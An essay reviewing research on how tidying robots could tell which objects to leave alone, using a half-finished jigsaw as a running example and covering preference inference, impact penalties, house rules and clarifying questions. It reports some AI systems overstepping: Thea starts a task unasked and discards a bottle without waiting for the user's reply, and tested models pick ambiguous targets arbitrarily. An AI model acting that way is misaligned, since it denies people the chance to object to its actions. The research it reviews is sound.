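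Examples of people choosing not to place an object needn't be hard to collect. The people Ramachandruni and Chernova hired for PARSEC were already choosing which objects to leave out, so a benchmark that scored those choices would have human answers for both where an object belongs and whether to place it at all.

### Unplaced is not the same as untouched

In APOR, the objects to put away have already been removed from the scene and put on a list. If the robot abstains from placing one, it stays on the list, and the benchmark doesn't specify where it is. This suits a bag of shopping, where the robot might shelve the rice and leave the birthday candles in the bag. But the jigsaw is half assembled on a particular spot on the floor, and its owner wants it to stay there. If the robot lifted it, failed to find a good surface and set it aside, that would count as a correct abstention in APOR, even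 though she would have lost a week's work.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a robot should move an object that is already on a surface. The teapot, the cushion and the scarf would be part of the starting scene, where they serve as evidence about the owner's habits and the robot can't touch them. This holds even for the objects that Collin and Ayub deliberately put on wrong surfaces. To test whether a robot leaves things alone, a designer would have to put every object in the room on the list, wherever it is, and replace UNPLACED with "stay where it is".

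Llontop and colleagues come closer to this with a robot that clears a path through clutter, because it must decide whether to move objects from where they already stand. An expert labelled 217 objects in 100 photographs as ones the robot may move or ones it must avoid. The system agreed with the expert on 85.7% of objects. A robot that never moved anything would have scored 56.7%, the share of objects labelled as ones to avoid. A method that knew every category in the test but gave each category a fixed label reached only 66.4%. The photographs deliberately included objects of the same kind in different situations, such as an empty cart and a cart with a laptop balanced on top, and a fixed label must be wrong for one of them.

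Those labels concern damage and what the robot can move, so some objects, such as large trees, are to be avoided because they are too heavy. The system's prompt includes an instruction not to move anything that looks carefully arranged, which would be a reason to leave the jigsaw alone. There would be less reason to leave the friend's scarf, which is light, soft and easy to pick up.

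## The present state of the room as evidence of what to keep

A robot that avoids moving anything carefully arranged is guessing that somebody arranged it and probably wouldn't have bothered without caring about the result. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this guess into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argue that people have already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, so a room is evidence of what its occupants want before anyone gives the robot an instruction.

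People often judge what to leave alone from the state of a room. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors would take care not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before, because it obviously took someone a lot of effort. The same reasoning applies to the half-finished jigsaw in the example living room.

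Shah and colleagues' main example is a vase, a standard example in this field since Amodei and colleagues' box-moving robot. Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through the vase. She forgets to mention the vase, but she has been walking around the same room and it is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can conclude that she wants it whole. It can't learn whether she likes the carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

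### From one room to a preference

Shah and colleagues represent Alice's preferences as a reward function, which gives every possible state of the room a score:

reward(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is a list of features of state s, such as the number of broken vases, and θ is a list of their weights. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. The robot knows the features and has to infer the weights.

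It sees only s₀, the room as it is when the robot arrives. It treats s₀ as the end of an unseen history in which Alice acted for T steps, and works out how likely she was to produce this room if her weights were θ:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ [ p(s₋T) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sum Σ runs over every history that ends in s₀, and the product Π runs over the steps of that history. The first term, p(s₋T), is the probability that the room began in state s₋T. The second, π(aₜ | sₜ, θ), is the probability that Alice takes action aₜ in state sₜ if her weights are θ. The third is the probability that this action turns sₜ into the next state, sₜ₊₁. This third term encodes what the robot knows about how the world works, including that vases can break but don't mend.

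In the model, Alice can make mistakes. She picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect if she takes it. She therefore nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

Suppose a resident has crossed the room twice, each time by one of two equally long routes, one of which goes through the vase. For simplicity, treat each crossing as a separate decision. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route with probability 0.5. If breaking it would reduce her reward by 3 units, she goes around it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.953. Of the four possible pairs of routes, only going around both times leaves the vase whole.

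| | She doesn't care | She cares |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before looking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the vase survives | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.953² ≈ 0.91 |
| Product of the two | 0.125 | 0.454 |
| Probability after seeing the vase whole | 0.22 | 0.78 |

After ten crossings, the vase would have a 0.1% chance of surviving if she didn't care about it and a 62% chance if she did. If the vase was still intact, the robot could be more than 99% sure that she cares.

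With many features, there are too many possible weights to list in a table. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), starts with a guess and adjusts the weights step by step towards those that best explain s₀, given a prior over the weights.

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would probably do nothing. The algorithm is based on the assumption that the room is the result of Alice getting what she wanted, so the present state tends to receive the highest reward of any available state. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred weights to λ times the weights for the robot's task, where λ sets how much the task counts.

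### What RLSP inferred in small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. The rooms were small enough for a program to account for every possible history. The table compares RLSP with a robot that follows only its task reward and with two penalties for changing the room. One penalty applies to any change in the features, and the other, relative reachability, applies to making other states harder to reach.

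| World | Task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that can break | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no task given | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, and the task includes this | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
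| Train needs batteries, but the task omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP inferred that Alice disliked broken trains but didn't care where the train was on the track.

The battery world most resembles tidying because the robot has to change something. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so RLSP inferred that using up batteries was fine, while the penalties discouraged the robot from touching the remaining battery.

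Only the apple world involves how Alice wants things organized. She had put two apples in a basket, and RLSP inferred that she wanted apples there, so the robot picked more. By the same reasoning, a robot that noticed joined jigsaw pieces might finish the jigsaw for her. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether a robot should take on tasks it has only inferred.

RLSP failed in the last world because Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it. But RLSP succeeded when the robot didn't know where she had started, because the robot then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase.

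### Simulating the past with learned models

A real living room has too many possible histories for a program to list, so Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample some likely ones. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one network to predict the action that led to a given state and another to predict the state before that action. By alternating between the two networks, the algorithm works backwards from the present.

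The algorithm then simulates forwards from the earlier state, using an agent that acts on the current guess about the person's preferences. If the guess is that she wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward simulations but is whole in the backward ones. The algorithm raises the weights of features that are more common in the backward simulations and lowers the weights of those more common in the forward ones. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to define a feature such as "number of broken vases" by hand.

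Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". From one snapshot of the cheetah running forwards, Deep RLSP learned to run and scored 4,591, compared with 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. A simpler method, which just rewards resembling the snapshot, scored 6,466. The results varied a lot between runs, but simulating the past clearly wasn't necessary for running. It did help with a more unusual skill, balancing on the front leg. Deep RLSP copied this fairly well from one snapshot, while the simpler method did far worse.

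A snapshot of the cheetah includes the speed of every joint, and the algorithm looked back at most ten steps for the balancing skill, but a week of work has gone into the jigsaw. Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train, and Lindner and Shah thought their approach to learning them was unlikely to work for real-world robots without further advances. A modern model that can interpret images may offer a shortcut, since it can judge from a photograph that a jigsaw took work without reconstructing each move.

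### Penalizing change instead

A designer could skip the inference and simply discourage the robot from changing things. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review methods of this form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(room now, baseline)

The baseline is the room to compare with, d measures the difference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

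The simplest baseline is the room as the robot found it. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) trains a simulated robot arm to carry one object across a home, with a penalty that grows with the total distance of the other objects from where they started.

| Training | Object delivered | Delivered with nothing else disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
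| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty added in a second stage | 80.1% | 46.5% |

When the penalty applied from the start, many agents learned to stop early without finishing the task. Adding it later worked much better, although the arm still disturbed something in more than 40% of its successful deliveries.

The method depends on the designer exempting the object that the arm is supposed to move. A tidying robot would need exemptions for the mug, the jumper, the remote control and the paperback, but not for the jigsaw, and working out which objects to exempt is the problem it has to solve.

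Without exemptions, the penalty applies to wanted and unwanted changes alike. As with a threshold on placement scores, a flat penalty low enough to let the robot move the remote control (a gain of 0.5) also lets it clear away the jigsaw (a gain of 0.8). A reward inferred from the room could subtract 0.1 for moving the remote control, which anyone might leave on a windowsill, and 2 for clearing away the jigsaw, so the robot would move only the remote control.

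The starting-state baseline also gives a robot reason to interfere with other people. In a test from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a robot takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it, because that would change the state of the world. At home, the robot might prevent its owner from adding pieces to her jigsaw.

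The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had never acted. But this gives the robot a reason to undo its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back to be smashed, because that is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. A tidying robot rewarded when the mug reached the kitchen might likewise carry the mug back to the living-room floor.

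A stepwise version compares each action only with skipping that action, so the robot has no reason to put the mug back. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a different flaw in this version with a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty for this when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

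The 2020 paper proposes rewarding the robot for keeping future tasks possible, such as putting flowers in the vase. The reward counts a task only to the extent that the robot could still have done it after leaving everything alone. In small gridworlds, an exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference. A learned approximation could handle a larger puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode there.

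Preserving future options suits tidying better than preserving positions. Moving the mug removes very few options, since anyone can move it back, whereas breaking up the jigsaw destroys a week's work. But the teapot is as easy to move back as the mug, so a penalty for removing options would hardly protect it. The penalty would also discourage the robot from throwing away an apple core, which is irreversible but is what the owner wants. And because the penalty depends on the robot's abilities, a robot that was good at jigsaws might incur little penalty for taking one apart.

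The designer also has to choose λ. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ step by step may go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related penalty for changing how well an agent could pursue other goals. It adjusts λ during use to control how often violations occur. A tidying robot would still need a score that treats the mug and the jigsaw differently.

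### The dirty socks

Suppose a pair of dirty socks is on the floor next to the jigsaw. Both have been there for a week, and the owner could have picked up either at any time. If the jigsaw's presence shows that she wants it there, then the socks' presence seems to show that she wants them there too.

The main objection to learning from the state of a room is that the room may not be how its owner wants it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues, who proposed the idea, acknowledge that a robot could hardly tell how clean someone wants a room if it is messy because they are too busy to clean it. In work on completing half-filled shelves, Ramachandruni and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that whatever is already in place follows the user's scheme.

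The likelihood formula can make the mistake worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wanted a clear floor would pick up the socks each evening with probability 0.9, and someone who didn't care would do so with probability 0.5. The chance that the socks are still there after seven evenings is 0.1⁷ for the first person and 0.5⁷ for the second, which is 78,125 times as high. The robot would be almost certain that she doesn't care, even though she has just had a tiring week.

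The best reply is that assembling the jigsaw took effort, while leaving the socks on the floor didn't. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) makes a similar distinction between keeping a vase intact, which takes care, and letting it get dusty, which takes none. If the robot's model of the owner includes the effort of picking things up, socks on the floor are compatible with almost any preference, so the robot learns very little from them and can follow the usual rule about socks. The jigsaw remains strong evidence because someone had to put the pieces together.

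People are good at this kind of inference. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review experiments in which people judged which of two block towers had taken more effort to build, and children worked out from open drawers whether someone had known where to look. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, model such judgements as reconstructing what a person did from the traces left behind, much as RLSP does. The tests of RLSP show that an algorithm can use effort as evidence in a gridworld, where it has an exact model of how everything works, but they don't include a room that is messy through neglect.

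Effort is also an imperfect guide to what someone wants to keep. A stack of flattened boxes by the front door took effort to make, but the owner wants it gone. Putting the teapot on the bookshelf took no more effort than putting it in the kitchen.

A robot could also consider how long something has lasted. Shah and colleagues found that when RLSP assumed Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still inferred correctly what the robot should avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. It did worse at inferring what Alice wanted done, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much.

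This helps with the vase but not with the socks. A vase could be broken on any day, so the longer it stays intact, the more the owner seems to be protecting it. But she could also pick up the socks on any day, so the longer they lie there, the less she seems to mind them. A jigsaw that she abandoned a month ago would also look better protected than one she started yesterday.

Watching the room repeatedly is more promising, because the robot can see what the owner eventually does with each object. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a model a timed log of objects moving around a home. In one evening, a chessboard goes from the bookshelf to the table at 18:00 and back at 19:00, while a plate sits in the sink for two hours before going back to the cupboard. A robot could learn from enough evenings like this that plates are only in the sink temporarily and belong in the cupboard. It could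 also notice that the jigsaw gains a few pieces every night, and that the socks go into the laundry every Sunday.

Researchers have tested repeated observation for other purposes. The log in *Robots That Take Initiative* helps a model predict what the person will need next. Ramachandruni and Chernova used several past arrangements to predict where objects go, but their participants had placed everything on purpose, so there were no neglected objects to detect. Deep RLSP imitated a simulated cheetah's jump much better from 50 snapshots than from one, but that task didn't involve neglected objects either.

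Even a long record wouldn't settle everything in the example room. Deep RLSP assumes a single person produced the state it observes, but the scarf is on the side table because of an arrangement between the owner and her friend. When the evidence from the room conflicts with the robot's instructions, as it will in any messy room, Shah and Krasheninnikov think the robot should ideally ask Alice what to do, but their algorithm just adds the two rewards together.

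## Rules, ownership and questions as ways to mark what stays

The owner of the example room could save her jigsaw by writing a house rule or answering a question from the robot. The robot might also learn who owns which objects and what it may do with them. Each method can supply information that placement examples leave out and that a robot can't reliably infer from the room.

### House rules in plain text

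A robot that runs on a language model can take a rule in ordinary words, with none of the retraining that TIDEE needed.

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) test robots that work from written information about a household. They rebuilt a real home in a simulator, in 50 layouts, and one of their tasks is to tidy a room. The robot receives a text that describes where belongings go and how to sort the rubbish, but no list of things to move. It must find the stray objects, put them away, throw out the waste and brush any stains off the coffee table. The task description also says that objects already in their correct places should be left undisturbed.

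The scoring enforces only part of this. Each job in the room is a subtask with a maximum number of points, and

score = 100 × (points earned on all subtasks) / (maximum points on all subtasks)

Partial progress earns points, and the simulator keeps checking finished placements, so a robot that puts a book on the table and later knocks it off can lose points. But Mao and colleagues don't mention a deduction for moving something that was in the right place from the start. In the example room, the subtasks would be to tidy the mug, the jumper, the remote control and the paperback. A robot that did all four and also boxed up the jigsaw could still score 100. Boxing up the jigsaw would only use up time, which matters because an episode ends after 120 simulated seconds without a rise in the score.

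A separate test, task discovery, does limit wrong choices. The robot only has to touch the objects that need attention, called targets, and it may touch at most two more objects than there are targets. With four targets, it could wrongly touch the jigsaw and the teapot and still get full marks, but a third wrong touch would cap its score at 75%. The best system touched 37.2% of the targets.

The tidying scores were low too. Each system attempted 30 rooms:

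| What controls the robot | Tidying score |
|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5, which turns images and instructions into movements | 0.7 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha, which also predicts what the camera will see next | 1.6 |
| Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Argon | 6.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 17.4 |
| Codex, with InternVLA-A1.5 as one of its tools | 17.6 |
| Codex, after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 20.7 |

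The last five rows are coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, in this case to move a robot. Their planners often picked sensible jobs and then got stuck retrying one of them. Across all the open-ended tasks, 82.1% of the execution problems that Mao and colleagues identified were movements that the robot couldn't make or that fell short. A robot that can't pick up a book is unlikely to disturb a jigsaw, so the missing penalty will matter more as robots get better at handling objects.

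The agents did better with written information when they hardly had to move. In another test, the robot reads a description of a need or a rule, such as which kinds of waste are recyclable, and must touch the one object that fits. Antigravity CLI got 80.0% of these right, Claude Code 60.0% and Codex 38.3%. The better models could probably follow an instruction such as "leave the half-finished jigsaw by the window".

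Somebody still has to write that line. If the household text says only that jigsaws go in the cupboard, then a jigsaw on the floor is out of place, and the instruction to leave correctly placed things undisturbed doesn't apply to it. The owner would have to add an exception when she started the jigsaw and delete it when she finished.

### One cleared desk

The desk-clearing robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* follows a more forgiving rule, which is to leave anything whose state is uncertain. It runs on a system called Thea, which started this run without being told to. Once the person had left the desk with objects still on it, Thea loaded a page of rules on what to remove, what to keep and how to report. Under those rules, the robot had only the empty juice bottle to throw away, and it left the laptop and its power bank in place.

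Thea then messaged the user that it would throw away the bottle and leave the rest. It didn't wait for a reply, so the user had no real chance to object. The robot picked up the bottle and dropped it in the bin.

This single demonstration had only one object to remove, so it doesn't show how often Thea would throw away something it should have kept. The paper's measured trials involve moving and delivering objects that somebody asked for. Thea also has a second model that checks each grasp or placement, which judged 93.3% of 90 test moments correctly. But it only compares the result with what the action was meant to achieve, so if the robot put a jigsaw in the cupboard as intended, the check would pass even if the jigsaw should have been left where it was.

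Under the rule about uncertain objects, the robot would probably leave the jigsaw alone, since it can't easily tell whether someone has finished with it. It might also leave the mug if there was still tea in it, and the paperback if it was lying open. The owner wouldn't have to write as much, but she would have to tidy up more herself.

Thea's designers treat the tidying rules as advice, which the model reads and weighs. They put limits that the model must never override into code that runs before an action and can block it. For now, that code mainly stops the robot from driving into things. A designer could also add a list of protected objects and have the code block any command to pick one up, but the robot would still have to recognise a listed object, such as the jigsaw, when reaching for it.

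### Whose it is and what it means to them

The friend's scarf needs a different kind of rule, such as "leave other people's things alone", which the robot can follow only if it knows whose scarf it is. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on this. Some systems recognise people and the objects they carry, and infer who owns what. Such a robot could have seen the friend arrive with the scarf. Other systems ask about ownership and update their estimates from the answers. Once the robot knows the owner, it can apply social norms about what it may do with that person's belongings.

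Ownership alone wouldn't help the robot decide to leave the jigsaw, though. The jigsaw and the teapot belong to the owner of the room, but so do the mug and the jumper, which she wants moved. Ownership would help more in a shared house, where a robot tidying for one person could leave another person's jigsaw alone.

To tell these four objects apart, the robot needs to know what each one means to her. Hu and colleagues include an object's emotional value and its role in someone's life in what they call personalized object knowledge. Their system, EgoAsk, collects this kind of knowledge by asking about objects while a person handles them. The person wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot, and the system works in four steps:

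1. It picks an object that stays in view, preferring the one that takes up the most space in the picture.
2. It looks up household jobs the robot might do with that object, such as washing it or putting it away. A language model, GPT-5, then lists personal facts that could change how the robot does them.
3. It drops the facts it already has and postpones questions that the person recently skipped.
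4. It scores each remaining gap from 0 to 2 for relevance to what she is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the gap with the highest result, or stays quiet if every result is zero.

Suppose the owner is doing a jigsaw by the window. "Where do you keep your puzzles?" might score 1 × 2 = 2, and "May I move this before you finish it?" might score 2 × 2 = 4, so the robot would ask the second question. (The scores are invented.) But it can only ask that question if the language model generated it in the second step. The model starts from jobs the robot could do, so it may well generate a question about where to put the jigsaw but none about whether to put it away.

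Hu and colleagues tried the system with 18 people in a laboratory furnished like a home. Each person tidied three boxes of five objects. With one box, participants decided for themselves what to tell the robot. With another, the robot saved its questions until the end, and with the third it asked as they tidied. It could ask at most three questions per object. The first four rows are average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher means more of a burden:

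| | Person decides what to say | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to think back to the moment | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Because the robot asked questions, people didn't have to guess what it needed to know. One participant realised they would hardly have mentioned an object's use and usual place unprompted. The owner of the jigsaw might not think to say that it is unfinished either, because that is obvious to her. The evidence on interruption is weaker, since the three conditions did not differ significantly overall.

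Hu and colleagues measured how teaching the robot felt to participants, but they did not check how accurate or complete the robot's knowledge was or have the robot use it to tidy. The participants were aged 19 to 33 and handled objects they had been asked to imagine were their own. Every object came out of a box for them to put somewhere, so they had little reason to teach the robot that something should stay where it was.

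Some of the participants' complaints apply to the jigsaw. When the robot said it had remembered an answer, one participant objected that this gave no clue to what it had remembered. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot repeat back the fact it has stored and, if the answer is unclear, ask whether it describes one occasion or a lasting habit. The instruction "leave the jigsaw on the floor" doesn't make clear which is meant.

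### Choosing which question to ask

A robot that asks about everything would soon bother its user more than the mess does. APRICOT, the 2024 system whose non-interactive version scored 0.53 on PARSEC, normally chooses questions to determine which of several possible descriptions of a user's preference is right.

A standard way to compare questions is by expected information gain, the average amount by which a question should reduce the robot's uncertainty. That uncertainty is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible account. Hu and colleagues report that another group has used this method for questions about ownership.

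Suppose the robot has three accounts of this owner, with invented probabilities. She puts all toys and puzzles away (0.5), she leaves unfinished projects where they are (0.25), or she leaves anything that is by the window (0.25). The entropy is 1.5 bits. It considers three questions:

| Question | "Yes" if she… | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Does a boxed puzzle on the sofa go in the cupboard? | Fits any account | 0 bits |
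| Should I put away the half-built Lego castle on the table? | Puts all toys away, or only protects the window | 0.81 bits |
| Should I put away the half-finished jigsaw by the window? | Puts all toys away | 1 bit |

The robot learns most by asking about the jigsaw, because its beliefs are evenly split over the answer. But if every account on its list puts the jigsaw in the cupboard, the robot has nothing to learn by asking, so it clears the jigsaw away without doing so. A language model could easily produce such a list if it wrote the accounts from placement examples alone.

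Information gain also ignores how serious a mistake would be. *Robots That Take Initiative* accounts for this better by measuring a robot's worth as the value it adds minus any extra burden it creates. That burden includes the effort of undoing the robot's mistakes and can include the overhead of dealing with the robot.

This leads to a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the owner wants an object left alone, B her benefit if the robot tidies something she wants tidied, L her loss if it makes a wrong move and c the cost of answering a question. If she answers correctly and the robot obeys, the expected values are:

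- Move it: (1 − p)B − pL
- Ask first: (1 − p)B − c
- Leave it: 0

Asking is better than moving when pL > c, and better than leaving when (1 − p)B > c.

Suppose a question takes 15 seconds of her time, so c is 0.25 minutes, and tidying any object saves her a minute. If the robot wrongly moves the mug, she loses a minute putting it back. With a 5% chance that she wants the mug left, pL is 0.05, which is less than c, so the robot should move it without asking. The jigsaw has taken her ten hours, so L is 600. With the same 5% chance, pL is 30, and the robot should ask. It should ask even if the chance is only one in a thousand. If the chance is 90%, it should leave the jigsaw alone without asking, because the question would take 0.25 minutes and tidying would save her only 0.1 minutes on average.

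Asking three questions about every object makes little sense. In a home with 300 objects, 900 questions at 15 seconds each would take nearly four hours. *Robots That Take Initiative* cites user studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching to one that needed constant instruction. One EgoAsk participant thought only a few of the objects were worth asking about.

The 15-second figure also applies only if the question comes at a good time. Another participant had moved on to later objects while the robot was still asking about the first. A robot that tidies while its owner is out may have to wait hours for an answer. It can leave the jigsaw where it is in the meantime, as long as it isn't programmed to treat no reply as permission to move it.

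### Robots that act when they should ask

A robot may fail to ask even when the request is plainly unclear. Yeke and colleagues tested six models on unclear or impossible instructions, counting a request for clarification as holding back. The best model held back on only 39.0% of these instructions. Across the six models, the rate was highest, at 41.3%, when an instruction named something that wasn't in the picture. It was 2.6% when an instruction could refer to several objects.

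Suppose the owner has a boxed jigsaw on the sofa and the half-finished one on the floor, and says "put the jigsaw away". Going by these results, the robot would almost always pick one and put it away. When Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures, the largest group, with 964 responses, was cases like this, where the model chose a target arbitrarily.

A bigger model did not help much within the GPT-5.4 family, and more reasoning made the results worse. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model find a workaround when it should stop. These models are older than the ones Mao and colleagues used, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

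Permission to hold back made far more difference. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots, held back 93.6% of the time when the prompt also included examples. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the new prompt makes a robot question a clear request.

A robot that asks too many questions could quickly become annoying. Suppose 5 in 100 instructions are unclear, and the robot asks about 94% of those and 20% of the clear ones. It would ask about 24 questions, 19 of them needless. (The 5 and the 20% are invented.) People who get four needless questions for every useful one may start to say yes without listening, even when the robot asks whether to put away an unfinished jigsaw.

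### Can it move, and should it move?

APOLLO queries a language model when it is uncertain whether to place an object. MessyNav, the path-clearing system from Llontop and colleagues, uses a model that processes images of an object to check whether the robot can move it and whether it should. The model then labels the object safe, fragile or immovable before the system plans what to do.

Llontop and colleagues ran the robot in 15 real scenes and counted a run as a success if it reached its goal without any unsafe contact:

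| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Separate check of each object | 10 of 15 |
| Planning straight from the picture | 6 of 15 |
| Separate check with one fixed label per kind of object | 4 of 15 |
| Avoiding anything taller than 20 centimetres | 2 of 15 |

With so few scenes, the gap between ten and six could be luck. The third row is still informative, because that robot also had a separate step and did no better than the one without. In one scene, a stack of books was balanced on a suitcase, and the robot planned to push the suitcase because a fixed label marks every suitcase as movable. If the separate step helps, it is probably because the model looks at the particular object and what is on or around it.

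The choice of model made little difference on the 217 labelled objects. MessyNav agreed with the expert on 85.7% of them using Gemini 3 Flash, 86.2% using GPT-5.6 Luna and 87.1% using Claude Opus 5.

The check needs no questions to the owner or rules from them, and it has a good chance of protecting the jigsaw because it covers whether an arrangement looks intentional. But it suits a robot crossing a room better than one tidying it. A robot on its way to a door can often drive around a china mug, but a tidying robot that avoids everything fragile will leave the mug on the floor.

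### The price of saving the jigsaw

The routes differ in what they ask of the owner:

| Route | Would it save the jigsaw? | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Written storage rules | No, if they put jigsaws in the cupboard | Writing them once |
| A written exception for this jigsaw | Yes, if the robot recognises it | Remembering to add it and later delete it |
| "Leave anything uncertain" | Probably | More mess left for her |
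| Ownership | No, because it is hers | Little, if the robot learns by watching |
| A question | Yes, if the robot thinks of asking | About 15 seconds, plus any needless questions |
| A check on whether it should move | Probably | Some fragile things left lying about |

The robot also has to leave the jigsaw alone every time it tidies. Suppose it tidies every evening for a week and judges the jigsaw afresh each time, with MessyNav's 85.7% chance of being right. If the judgements were independent, the probability of it leaving the jigsaw alone all week would be 0.857⁷, or about 34%. They wouldn't be independent, since the robot would be using the same model on much the same jigsaw, but each new judgement is another chance to get it wrong. If the robot stores the owner's answer, it can use that answer on all seven evenings.

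The reliable arrangement that takes her the least effort is therefore probably for the robot to judge from the jigsaw's appearance that someone may still be working on it, ask her once and keep the answer. Thea can already do most of this. It can ask before it touches something personal, and it can store a settled answer so that it doesn't ask again. In its published demonstrations, though, the only question it asked a user was which drink to bring when there was no water.

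The robot would also have to store the condition "until I finish it" with her answer, and detect when she has fitted the last piece. Otherwise it would leave the completed jigsaw on the floor until she told it otherwise.
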